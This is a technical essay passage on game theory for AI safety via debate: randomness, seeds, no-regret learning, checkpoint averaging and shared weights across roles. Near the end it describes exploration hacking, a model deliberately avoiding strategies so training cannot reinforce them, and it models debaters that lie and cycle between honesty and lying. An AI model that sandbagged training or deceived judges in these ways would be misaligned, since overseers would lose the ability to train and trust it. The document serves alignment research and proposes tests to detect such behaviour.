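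Suppose a player has two random bits for four rounds. It could toss a coin in each of the first two rounds and then repeat the results. An opponent who knows this breaks even on average in the first two rounds and wins the last two, for an average payoff of 0.5 per round.

Budinich and Fortnow prove that no cleverer use of the bits can do better. If a player has only (1 − γ)n random bits, where γ is the missing share, the opponent can win at least γ per round on average. The opponent does this as follows:

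1. List every plan that the player's random bits could produce.
2. After each round, cross out the plans that disagree with what the player just did.
3. In the next round, predict whatever most of the remaining plans would do.

To see why this works, let p be the share of the remaining plans that agree with the prediction. The opponent's expected payoff in that round is 2p − 1. The player's move also reveals some information about its random bits, and the expected amount is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with logarithms to base 2. For any p from 1/2 to 1, these add up to at least 1:

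(2p − 1) + (−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)) ≥ 1.

If the plans are evenly split, the opponent wins nothing on average but learns one bit. If they all agree, the opponent learns nothing but is sure to win 1. At p = 0.75, payoff and information add up to 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. They add up to at least 1 in each round, and so to at least n over n rounds. The opponent can learn at most (1 − γ)n bits, so its total payoff must be at least γn. For example, a player with 80 random bits for 100 rounds loses at least 0.2 per round on average, so the opponent wins an average of at least 60 rounds instead of 50.

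Conversely, if both players have (1 − γ)n random bits, they can toss coins until the bits run out and then follow fixed patterns. Neither can then gain more than γ per round by switching strategies. So the players can be within γ of an equilibrium exactly when both have (1 − γ)n random bits.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends this to every repeated two-player zero-sum game that requires mixing. It measures randomness by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and less for a biased one. If equilibrium play in one round needs at least β bits, then equilibrium play over n rounds needs at least βn. In the rebuttal game, the honest side prepares R1 with probability 2/3, which has an entropy of about 0.92 bits, so it needs about 92 bits over 100 repetitions. If it has only a fixed fraction of that, an opponent with unlimited computing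 power can gain a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts.

How much randomness the players need depends on whether their interests are opposed. Hubáček and colleagues describe a partly cooperative game in which both players cooperate in every round except the last, when each tosses one coin. A player who stops cooperating early gains at most 3, then loses at least that much because the other player punishes it for the rest of the game. One random bit each is therefore enough for any number of rounds. Players in a zero-sum game can't use this threat because they have no cooperation to withdraw.

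### Stretching a short seed

The opponent's method of listing plans is extremely slow, because 80 random bits allow up to 2^80 plans, or about 10^24. If the opponent has to finish in a reasonable time, a player may need far fewer random bits.

A pseudorandom generator is a fixed program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. It is cryptographic if no efficient program can distinguish its output from truly random bits noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographic generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

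Budinich and Fortnow use this to show how much randomness players need when they must run in polynomial time. If one-way functions exist, then for any δ above 0 and large enough n, both players can use just n^δ random bits over n rounds and still be close to an equilibrium. The most that either player could gain per round by deviating shrinks faster than 1/n^k for every k. With δ = 1/2, for example, a million rounds would take 1,000 bits.

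The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient opponent could win some round noticeably more than half the time against a player that uses the generator. Anyone could then take a string of unknown origin, use it to play against this opponent and see who wins that round. The opponent would win half the time against a truly random string and more often against the generator's output, so this would be an efficient way to tell them apart, which a cryptographic generator rules out by definition.

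The assumption that one-way functions exist is also necessary. Hubáček and colleagues show that without them, an efficient opponent can gain something in matching pennies from any efficient player with even one random bit fewer than n. They show the same for other zero-sum games with no weakly dominant pure strategy when the player's number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The opponent learns about the player's hidden seed from the player's moves. After enough rounds, it can predict the next move and respond to it.

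This guarantees a smaller gain than an unlimited opponent could make. The efficient opponent in the proof plays safely until it makes its prediction, exploits the player in that one round and then plays safely again, so its average gain per round shrinks as the game gets longer. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient opponent can always secure a gain that doesn't shrink.

Budinich and Fortnow also show that a player can make up for having less randomness by using more computing time. Under a further assumption about how hard certain computations are, the player needs only about log n random bits if the opponent has a fixed polynomial time limit and the player may run for longer.

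### Seeds in a sampled debate

A language model's sampler usually draws its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, so it can play at most one pure strategy per seed. Suppose the seed has 64 bits and the debater writes 400 tokens, with an average entropy of 1 bit per token. Truly random sampling would then have an entropy of 400 bits, but a mixture of 2^64 pure strategies can have at most 64. The sampler therefore can't be exactly equivalent to the behavioral strategy that the model's probabilities describe.

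An opponent with unlimited computing power could exploit this if it knew the weights and the random number generator. After about 64 tokens, typically only one seed would fit the transcript, and the opponent could then predict the debater's response to any statement. Private reasoning would make this harder, because the opponent wouldn't see all the tokens that used up random numbers.

If the generator is cryptographic and the model, the opponent and the judge all run efficiently, the sampler is as good as the behavioral strategy against that opponent. The whole debate can then serve as the test in Budinich and Fortnow's proof. If the opponent won noticeably more often against the generator than against true randomness, the debate would distinguish the two, which no efficient test can do when the generator is cryptographic. This holds even if the opponent knows the weights and the generator,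 as long as it doesn't know the seed.

This argument doesn't cover a generator designed only to pass ordinary statistical tests, because an opponent may still be able to predict the next number from earlier ones. The theorems also describe what happens as seeds grow longer, so they don't establish whether any particular length is safe. A 32-bit seed is too short under any generator, since it has only about 4.3 billion possible values. An opponent that can see all the debater's text can compute the token probabilities once, then rerun the generator with each seed to check whether it reproduces the text.

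The proofs for doubly-efficient debate with random judgments cover opponents with unlimited computing power, but they require honest debaters to supply uniformly random numbers. If an honest debater instead takes its numbers from a generator with a short seed, such an opponent could work out the seed from the early numbers and steer the later steps of the computation. The guarantee would then hold only against opponents that can't break the generator. To keep the original guarantee, designers would have to supply truly random numbers at every step.

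## Can one network play the average strategy that learning theory promises?

One network can play the average strategy, at least approximately, if it is large enough and is trained to. Ordinary self-play doesn't usually produce such a network. The classic theorems about learning in zero-sum games are about the average of all the strategies a player used during training, but training leaves the developer with only the latest weights, whose strategy may be quite different. To get the average, the developer has to save earlier checkpoints and either draw one at random before each debate or train another network to imitate them.

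### What no-regret learning guarantees

A player's regret is the amount it would have gained by using the best single strategy in every game, instead of the strategies it actually used. Suppose the players use strategies x1, …, xT and y1, …, yT over T games. The first player's average regret is

max over x of (1/T) × sum over t of [u(x, yt) − u(xt, yt)].

A learning method is no-regret if this average falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

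If both players' average regret is at most ε, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rely on this standard result, and its proof is short. Let X and Y be the two average strategies, and let m be the first player's average payoff during training. Playing x against each yt in turn earns the same on average as playing x against Y. The first player's low regret therefore means that

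max over x of u(x, Y) ≤ m + ε,

and the second player's means that

min over y of u(X, y) ≥ m − ε.

So X earns at least m − ε against any opponent, and no strategy earns more than m + ε against Y. The value of the game lies between m − ε and m + ε, so neither average strategy has an exploitability above 2ε. The proof does not bound the exploitability of the last strategies, xT and yT.

Matching pennies shows the difference. Suppose the matching player's checkpoints alternate between playing heads with probability 0.9 and with probability 0.1. An opponent who knows the current checkpoint can choose the side it plays less often and win 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per game on average, so each checkpoint has an exploitability of 0.8. If the player instead picks one of the two checkpoints by a fair coin toss before each game, it plays heads with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and its exploitability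 is zero.

Training can easily produce checkpoints like these. While the matching player favors heads, its opponent learns to favor tails. The matching player then shifts to tails, the opponent shifts to heads, and the cycle repeats. Something similar happens in fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player responds as well as possible to the opponent's average play so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. But *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation* points out that a fictitious player's choice at any given time is deterministic. The player therefore never plays the mixed strategy itself.

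The latest strategy does converge under some methods, which is called last-iterate convergence. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) covers this for zero-sum games.

### Cycles of honesty and lying

Irving and colleagues hope that debate training will be stable around its equilibria, but they describe one way it could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, but once nobody lies, they forget how to expose lies. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. This could happen even in a debate where the best strategy is pure.

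Averaging would not necessarily fix it. Suppose an honest Alice wins half her debates, a lie that Bob exposes always loses, and a lie that he misses always wins. The value for Alice is 0.5, which she can guarantee by being honest. Now suppose that throughout training, Alice lies in a quarter of the games and Bob has forgotten how to respond each time. If he had exposed every lie, he would have won those games and done no worse in the others, so his average regret stays at 0.25. Alice's average strategy lies a quarter of the time. Against an opponent who exposes every lie, it wins 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 of the time, so its exploitability is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125.

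The guarantee fails here because Bob forgets, which keeps his regret high. If both debaters had vanishing regret, and every equilibrium were honest, the average strategy would put less and less probability on lying.

Irving and colleagues suggest training against a pool of opponents from different stages of training. Bob would then keep facing old checkpoints that lie, and so keep practicing his replies. They say this isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used such a pool, but later versions didn't.

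### Drawing a checkpoint or imitating the average

The most direct way to play the average strategy is to save the checkpoints and pick one at random before each debate. This is a mixed strategy over networks. The debater has to keep the same checkpoint for the whole debate, and the opponent must not learn which one it is.

The developer can instead train a single network to reproduce the average strategy's probabilities at every position, which gives a behavioral strategy. The average at each position has to weight each checkpoint by the chance that it would have made the debater's own earlier statements, as in the proof of Kuhn's theorem. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) defines the average strategy with the same weights.

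Suppose there are two equally likely checkpoints, A and B. A opens with argument L with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and otherwise they open with R. On the second turn, A always plays x and B always plays y. After L, the average strategy plays x with probability

(0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

It would be a mistake to give A and B equal weight at this point and play x half the time. A debater that has opened with L is much more likely to be using A. The mistake changes the probability of every debate:

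| Debater's two arguments | Correct average | Equal weights on the second turn |
|---|---|---|
| L, then x | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| L, then y | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| R, then x | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| R, then y | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Suppose x supports only L, y supports only R, and the judge rewards a debater whose arguments fit together. Then the correct average wins 90% of the time and the equal-weight version wins 50%.

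Averaging the networks' weights can produce a different strategy from averaging their strategies. Suppose a model has a single weight s and plays heads with probability exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1). It plays heads with probability 0.9 when s = ln 9 and 0.5 when s = 0, so the average strategy plays heads with probability 0.7. Averaging the two weights gives s = ln 3, and the model then plays heads with probability 0.75.

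A network can learn the correct probabilities by imitating whole debates. If A and B each play 1,000 debates, about 900 of A's and 100 of B's will open with L. In those 1,000 debates, x follows L about 900 times, so a network trained to predict the next argument will give x a probability of about 0.9 after L.

But the checkpoints need to face the same opponents. In ordinary self-play they don't, because the opponent changes during training too. Suppose Bob challenges L 90% of the time when A is the current checkpoint and 10% of the time when B is. Among the transcripts in which Bob challenges L, those from A outnumber those from B by 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 81 to 1. A network trained on them would play x with probability 0.988. The correct probability is still 0.9, since the opponent's choices don't appear in the formula. The developer can avoid this error by having every checkpoint debate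 the same opponents after training.

A player can also calculate the average exactly during play by running every saved network on the game so far and weighting each by the probability it gave to the player's own moves (Steinberger, 2019, *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*). In poker this typically takes a few seconds. Steinberger proves that if the saved networks are accurate, an opponent can't tell from the play alone whether a player calculates the average or draws one network per game. A network trained to imitate the average lacks this guarantee, because it learns from a limited sample.

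### From poker to language models

Researchers developed these methods largely for poker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play, which gives each player two networks. The first learns a best response to the opponents' average play. The second approximates the player's own average strategy by imitating its past best responses. In tests on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, each player used its best-response network in 10% of games, and those games kept supplying new examples for the second network to imitate.

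Neural fictitious self-play approached an equilibrium in Leduc hold'em, while ordinary reinforcement learning methods diverged. It depended on a memory that held a random sample of the player's best responses from all of training. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent responses, training diverged. The method is also slower than the original fictitious play. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that in matching pennies, fictitious play converged in 200 iterations and the neural version in more than 3,000.

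Brown and colleagues' Deep CFR builds on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which applies no-regret learning separately at each information set. CFR keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the player's strategy at the time. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If three actions have totals of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

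Large games have too many information sets to store these totals in a table. Brown and colleagues trained a network with 98,948 parameters to estimate the totals in a poker game with over a billion information sets. They then trained a separate network to imitate the average strategy. While their program collects one player's choices for this second network, it tries all of the other player's actions, so the other player's strategy doesn't distort how much each choice counts in the average. They prove that the players' average regret eventually falls below a bound that depends on the networks' errors, so with imperfect networks the average strategy may remain some distance from an equilibrium.

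Steinberger left out the imitating network and instead drew a saved network before each game, which lowered exploitability in Leduc hold'em. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) continues this line of research and describes how the original Deep CFR kept a separate store of past strategies to approximate the average.

Saving every checkpoint is practical for networks this small. Steinberger calculates that 25,000 of them would take only 10 gigabytes. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per parameter, so 25,000 checkpoints would need 400 terabytes, and a developer would have to keep far fewer. Brown and colleagues note that a subset may be enough for low exploitability, but Steinberger found that results got worse when the program had to discard some networks at random.

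Imitation may suit language models better, because they already learn by predicting text. A developer could have a few dozen checkpoints debate a common set of opponents and then train one model on the transcripts. The debate experiments covered earlier used ordinary self-play instead. Kenton and colleagues' best accuracy came from a single checkpoint at the peak of training, and guarantees about average strategies don't apply to a checkpoint chosen this way.

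### Can one network hold the mixture?

Imitation can succeed only if a single network can represent the average of many. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues studied this in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2021), for games in which each player chooses the weights of a neural network. The minimax theorem doesn't apply directly to such games, because a mixture of two networks may not correspond to any single network of the same size. They prove a weaker version in three steps.

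They first let the players choose any mixture of networks. If the set of networks is closed and bounded, this game has a value, as one would expect from von Neumann's theorem.

They then show that a finite mixture is enough to get within ε of this value. The number of networks it needs is at most about

(4D²p / ε²) × ln(6RL / ε²),

where D is the largest change in payoff that a player can cause by switching networks, p is the number of parameters, R limits the size of the parameters, and L limits how fast the payoff changes with them. The 1/ε² is typical of random sampling, since halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples. The factor p reflects the fact that the mixture has to do well against every possible opponent network at once.

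Finally, they combine the mixture into one larger network. Each of their networks turns a random number z between 0 and 1 into an action. To combine K of them, they divide this range into K equal parts and assign one subnetwork to each. The value of z then determines both which subnetwork acts and what random input it receives. The combined network has roughly K times as many parameters as each subnetwork and reproduces the mixture almost exactly.

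Under the resulting theorem, there is a pair of networks with p parameters each that no sufficiently small network can beat by more than about ε. If the opponents have q parameters each, a good mixture of networks that size needs about q/ε² networks, or q²/ε² parameters in total. Setting this total equal to p gives q = ε√p, ignoring constants and a logarithm. For p = 8 billion and ε = 0.1, q is about 9,000. The guarantee would therefore cover only opponents with nearly a million times fewer parameters, whereas in self-play the opponent is the same size.

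This is a worst-case calculation, and Gidel and colleagues expect much smaller mixtures to be enough in practice. For example, matching pennies needs only two checkpoints. They also trained two small networks on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides an army among several battlefields. With three battlefields, the networks learned to avoid splitting the army evenly or putting all of it on one battlefield, and a best-responding opponent gained less and less against them.

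Multi-turn debate meets only some of the theorem's assumptions. The main assumption is that the payoff is bilinear, so that a mixture of networks earns the average of what they earn separately. This holds if the player draws one network and uses it for the whole debate, but not if the player averages the networks' probabilities at each turn. In the example with L and R, checkpoints A and B each win 90% of the time, but averaging their probabilities at each turn wins only 50%.

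Gidel and colleagues say that games between reinforcement-learning policies meet this assumption. Their example is AlphaStar, an agent that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its policy depends on a random z that describes, among other things, how to start building. A debater could use a private random string in the same way if the string stays in its context for the whole debate. Without one, the model would need to infer from the transcript how much weight to give each subnetwork. A larger network might do this by running all the subnetworks and multiplying their probabilities, as in Steinberger's exact calculation, but the theorem's construction doesn't include that step.

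The theorem also assumes that the payoff doesn't jump when the weights change slightly. This is reasonable for a model that samples its words, because its probabilities change smoothly. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the weights can switch the top token and reverse the result of a debate.

The proof also assumes a simple fully connected network that takes a single random number and outputs a list of numbers, while a language model reads a long text and writes another one. Gidel and colleagues believe they could relax the restriction on how each unit calculates its output, but they expect extending the proof to more than one random input to be very challenging. Their work therefore makes it plausible that a large language model could play a useful average strategy, but it doesn't prove this or show that training would find the right weights.

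### Debate with optimization oracles

Another problem with using no-regret learning in debate is the number of possible statements. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) estimated that there are perhaps 2^1000 strategies and said even that might be too low. Standard no-regret algorithms update a probability for every action, so they could not finish even one round.

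*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) suggests treating an AI model as an optimization oracle, a black box that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. No efficient algorithm can achieve low regret in general using only this oracle. The paper therefore assumes a "smooth" oracle, which adds random noise to each action's total past payoff before choosing the highest.

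Matching pennies shows why noise helps. A player who always picks the side with the better record is predictable, so an opponent who does the same calculation can win every round. The better of always playing heads and always playing tails would have at least broken even, so the player's average regret is at least 1. With enough noise added to each side's record, the opponent cannot predict the choice. If the noise has the Gumbel distribution, this is the Gumbel-max trick from an earlier section, with past payoffs in place of token scores.

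With a smooth oracle, a known algorithm has total regret of order √(T ln N) over T rounds with N actions. If N is 2^1000, then ln N is about 693, so reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 69,300 rounds, ignoring constants. That is a lot of debates, but far fewer than the number of actions.

Chen and colleagues' own algorithm also limits internal regret, which measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used it. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

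1. It draws many sets of random noise.
2. For each set, the oracle finds the change to the player's past behavior that would have helped most, counting the noise. The change may replace one action with another or replace all actions with a single one.
3. The algorithm averages these changes.
4. It finds a strategy that the averaged change leaves almost exactly as it was, and plays that strategy.

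The last step works because a player loses nothing by ignoring a change that would have had no effect. Both kinds of regret are then of order √(T ln N), and the computing time per round grows only polynomially with T. In a zero-sum debate, low ordinary regret is enough to approach an equilibrium, so the extra guarantee matters mainly in other games.

These results count each call to the oracle as a single step. A real language model would have to find the best of all possible statements, and Chen and colleagues assume that it can but don't demonstrate it. Hazan said in the talk that the algorithm was "not yet practical".

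Their experiment tests a much looser version of the idea. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions from the easier part of the QuALITY dataset. For up to five rounds, one debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. After each round, the judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

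In the control condition, all the models always chose the most likely token. Chen and colleagues then tried adding noise to the probabilities that the debaters saw, sampling the debaters' words at temperature 0.8, and doing both. All three changes raised the share of correct verdicts, and the increase from doing both was statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.045).

This is weak evidence, since a p-value of 0.045 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three variants. The experiment also involved no training and didn't measure regret or exploitability. It suggests that some randomness may help a judge reach the right answer, but it doesn't show that the debaters came any closer to an equilibrium.

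### What the debate safety case requires of training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The argument requires training to have reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.

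This condition applies to the policy across all debates rather than to the strategy in any one debate, so a sampled debater can meet it even if it sometimes draws a poor statement. But the model that training produces has to meet the condition, and no-regret learning only guarantees something about the average strategy.

Buhl and colleagues divide the requirement into three claims: an efficient pair of models at equilibrium exists, training has settled at a local equilibrium, and this local equilibrium is approximately global. For the second claim, they suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable. Self-play scores could be misleading here. When two players cycle through strategies in matching pennies, each may break even on average over the cycle, so their average scores look flat even though every checkpoint is exploitable.

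They also propose a more informative test, but its purpose is to detect exploration hacking, their main worry about the third claim. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. To run the test, a developer would hold Alice's policy fixed and continue to train Bob. If Alice's reward falls significantly, she wasn't playing as well as she could have.

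The same test would reveal cycling, because it estimates Alice's exploitability. If Alice were the matching player with heads at 0.9, Bob would soon learn to play tails, and her payoff would fall to −0.8. If she drew one of the two checkpoints before each game, Bob could not gain by learning to favor heads or tails. A small fall in her payoff would be less conclusive than a large one, since Bob's training may have missed the best response.

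Buhl and colleagues say they don't know whether standard training methods can reach an equilibrium in a realistic amount of time. In a post based on the same paper, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists whether training reliably reaches equilibrium as a question for further experiments. Buhl and colleagues also propose retraining the model throughout its use, so a developer would have to keep checking for cycles.

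A developer could try to meet the requirement with a mixture of checkpoints, but the result would depend on how often the system draws a new one. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 always lies, the others never do, and a research project involves 200 answers. If the system draws a checkpoint for each answer, the project will contain two lies on average. If it draws one checkpoint for the whole project, the average is still two, but there is a 1% chance that all 200 answers are lies. The safety case assumes that the agent can't make enough harmful errors within one project to sabotage it, so the developer would need to draw a new checkpoint for each answer.

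## Can one set of weights represent both sides of an equilibrium?

Irving and colleagues recommend using the same weights for both debaters because this makes them equally strong. But two equally strong players may need different strategies. In the rebuttal game, for example, the honest side should prepare R1 two thirds of the time, while the liar should use L1 one third of the time.

One set of weights can represent both strategies if the model knows which side it is playing and has enough capacity to treat the two sides differently. With less capacity, changing one side's strategy may also change the other's, in which case the usual definition of an equilibrium no longer fits. The two debaters also need separate random draws, which shared weights don't prevent but some ways of running the model do.

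### Playing without a role label

Suppose two copies of a model play rock-paper-scissors and receive the same prompt. Their weights and contexts are identical, so they have the same probability of choosing each action, even if their sampled actions differ. They can therefore reach only symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy.

In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose all three actions equally often. Because this equilibrium is symmetric, a model without a role label can reach it, but only by randomizing.

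Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium if players can mix. His proof uses a rule for adjusting strategies:

1. For each player, calculate the gain from switching to each pure strategy while the opponent's strategy stays the same. Count losses as zero.
2. Add each gain to the current probability of that pure strategy.
3. Rescale each player's probabilities so that they add up to 1.

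The rule leaves a pair of strategies unchanged exactly when neither player can gain by switching, so an unchanged pair is an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists, because the rule is continuous and never leads outside the set of possible pairs. The theorem also requires this set to be closed, bounded and convex, where convex means it contains every average of its members.

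In a symmetric game, the rule adjusts both players' strategies in the same way if they start out identical, so they stay identical. The pairs of identical strategies therefore form a smaller convex set that the rule maps into itself, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in that set too.

In rock-paper-scissors, swapping the players' actions reverses the sign of the payoff. Raghavan proves in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that every game with this property has a value of 0 and that both players have the same optimal strategies. Neither player can guarantee more than 0, because the opponent could use the same strategy and break even on average.

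Nash's definition of symmetry is broader than this. It also covers games in which the players can change places only if their strategies change names. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gives the following example, where the numbers are the first player's payoffs:

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 | Second plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays 1** | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
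| **First plays 2** | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| **First plays 3** | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **First plays 4** | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the players swap roles and the strategies are renumbered so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 1, every payoff changes sign, so the value of the game is 0. But the first player's only optimal strategy is to play 1 and 3 with probability one half each, while the second player's is to play 2 and 4 with probability one half each.

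A model that can't tell which player it is can't play both sides of the equilibrium. If it plays strategies 1 and 3 in both positions, the first player wins 1 per game on average instead of 0. Playing all four strategies equally often keeps exploitability as low as possible, but it is still 0.5 in each position.

In a debate, the transcript often reveals the model's position even without a role label. For example, if debaters take turns, one that sees an empty transcript must be the first speaker. In symmetric games, a program can instead rewrite the input so that the model always sees the game from the same side. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this for chess, where one policy plays both colors after a fixed function rearranges the description of the board.

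### Tossing a coin for the roles

Most debates aren't symmetric, because one side speaks first or defends a particular answer. But any game becomes symmetric if the players toss a coin for their roles. The post *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games* gives the example of tossing for white in chess. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) calls this method role-based symmetrization.

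A strategy for the enlarged game is a pair (x, y), where x is what the player does as Alice and y is what it does as Bob. Let u be Alice's payoff and −u Bob's. A player with the pair (x, y) facing one with (x′, y′) earns on average

½ u(x, y′) − ½ u(x′, y).

Exchanging the two pairs reverses the sign of the payoff, so by Raghavan's result the enlarged game has value 0 and both players can use the same optimal pair.

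The opponent can choose x′ and y′ separately, so the pair (x, y) guarantees

½ [min over y′ of u(x, y′) − max over x′ of u(x′, y)].

The minimum equals v minus the exploitability of x, and the maximum equals v plus the exploitability of y, where v is the value of the original game. The two v's cancel, so the exploitability of the pair is the average of the exploitabilities of x and y. This average is zero exactly when x is optimal for Alice and y is optimal for Bob.

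A model of unlimited capacity can use one set of weights to represent both sides of any equilibrium. The role label is part of its context, so Alice's positions and Bob's positions belong to different information sets, and the model's probabilities in one role need not resemble those in the other.

The same reasoning applies to approximate equilibria. If a model can't gain more than ε on average by changing its pair of strategies, it can't gain more than 2ε in either role, because it plays each role half the time. If it plays a role in a share r of its games, the bound for that role is ε/r. In a role that comes up in 1% of games, the model could be playing up to 100ε below its best.

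*Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) shows how large this effect can be in a different construction, where each player chooses from one list of both roles' strategies and gets a nonzero payoff only if the two players choose different roles. In one version of the paper's example, both players choose the first role about 99% of the time. Neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching strategies, but in the original game, the player in the first role could raise its payoff from 0.01 to 1. The mistake lowers a player's payoff very little in the enlarged game because the opponent rarely chooses the second role.

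Irving and colleagues suggest two alternatives to a coin toss. One is to hold two debates, with the roles reversed in the second, and ask the judge who did better overall. This is also symmetric, but the judge has to follow twice as much argument. The other is to give one side extra points, as Go does for the player who moves second. A coin toss is simpler, but it is fair only on average. If the first speaker can win with a false answer, it can still do so after the toss.

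### When the role label has too little effect

A model with limited capacity may be unable to separate the roles completely. In the rebuttal game, let option 1 be R1 for the honest side and L1 for the liar. At equilibrium, the honest side's odds of choosing option 1 are 2 to 1 and the liar's are 1 to 2, so the role label has to change the odds by a factor of four.

Suppose a small model can change them by at most a factor of k. The table shows the pairs that minimize the larger of the two sides' exploitabilities. The two exploitabilities are equal at these pairs.

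| Largest factor k | Honest side chooses R1 | Liar chooses L1 | Exploitability of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.613 | 0.442 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

A large language model can respond much more strongly to a role label than this. It could also contain two networks and use the label to choose between them, like the combined networks that Gidel and colleagues built. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore represent roughly any pair of debaters with 4 billion parameters each. But a model that used all 8 billion for one role might still beat it.

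La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, discuss the same difficulty in a game where one model plays both an attacker, who writes prompts meant to produce harmful responses, and a defender, who tries to respond safely. They argue that the attacker can't adapt without changing the defender, because both use the same parameters. But their formulas leave out the instructions that distinguish the two roles. With these instructions and enough capacity, a model could in principle change its behavior in one role without changing it in the other. Their argument is more plausible for a real network, because the same parameters affect its behavior in both roles.

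### Equilibrium when the two sides are linked

To check whether (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium, we change x with y fixed, then change y with x fixed. This assumes that every available x can go with every available y, so that the available pairs form a product set. With shared weights, the only available pairs are those that one set of weights can produce.

In the first row of the table, both sides must have the same probability of choosing option 1. The honest side would do better by raising its probability from 5/9 to 2/3 while the liar stayed at 5/9, but no setting of the weights produces that pair.

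Nash's existence proof fails for the same reason. Suppose both sides choose option 1 with probability 2/3. The update rule in his proof raises the honest side's probability to 5/7, because R1 does better than R2 against this liar. The liar's two arguments do equally well, so its probability stays at 2/3. The model can't produce this new pair, because the two probabilities differ. In a symmetric game, the rule would have kept them equal.

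Brouwer's theorem also requires a convex set, and the pairs of strategies a network can produce may not form one. Two settings of the weights may each produce a pair of strategies while no setting produces the average of those two pairs.

Economists have a weaker notion of equilibrium for cases where one player's choice limits another's. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to an option that the other players' choices leave open. Gérard Debreu introduced the notion in 1952, and economists used it to study markets, where what people can afford depends on prices, which depend on what others do.

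In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) proved that such equilibria exist when each player's constraints depend on everyone's strategies. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* reduces the case of a single shared constraint to an ordinary game and derives Rosen's result from earlier work by Arrow and Debreu. These theorems rely on conditions such as convexity, so they don't automatically cover neural networks.

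Even where it applies, the guarantee that an equilibrium exists can mean very little. If the liar and the honest side must have equal probabilities, each side's probability fixes the other's. Neither can deviate, so every available pair is an equilibrium in Debreu's sense.

A normalized equilibrium is a stricter version that allows both sides to move together. For each move from one pair to another available pair, we add up what each side would gain if its opponent had not moved. The original pair is a normalized equilibrium if this total is never positive. *Computing Normalized Equilibria in Convex-Concave Games* presents algorithms for finding these equilibria in a class of games that includes zero-sum games with convex joint constraints.

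In the rebuttal game, if the honest side chooses R1 with probability p and the liar chooses L1 with probability q, the honest side wins with probability

u(p, q) = 1 − 0.5p − q + 1.5pq.

Suppose both sides move from s to t. The honest side's gain against the old liar is u(t, s) − u(s, s), and the liar's gain against the old honest side is u(s, s) − u(s, t). The total is

u(t, s) − u(s, t) = 0.5(t − s),

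which is positive whenever t is larger than s. The only normalized equilibrium is therefore s = 1, where the honest side always prepares R1, the liar always uses L1, and the honest side wins every time.

The honest side wins only because the liar can't switch to L2 without also changing the honest side's rebuttal. A liar with separate weights could use L2 and win half the time. This pair is also further from the true equilibrium than the compromise in the table, since the honest side's exploitability is 1/6 and the liar's is 1/3.

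The solution is the same if two players each choose a whole model and then toss a coin to decide who plays which role. A model with probability t beats a model with probability s in a fraction ½ + ¼(t − s) of games, so no other model with the same limitation can win more than half its games against a model with s = 1.

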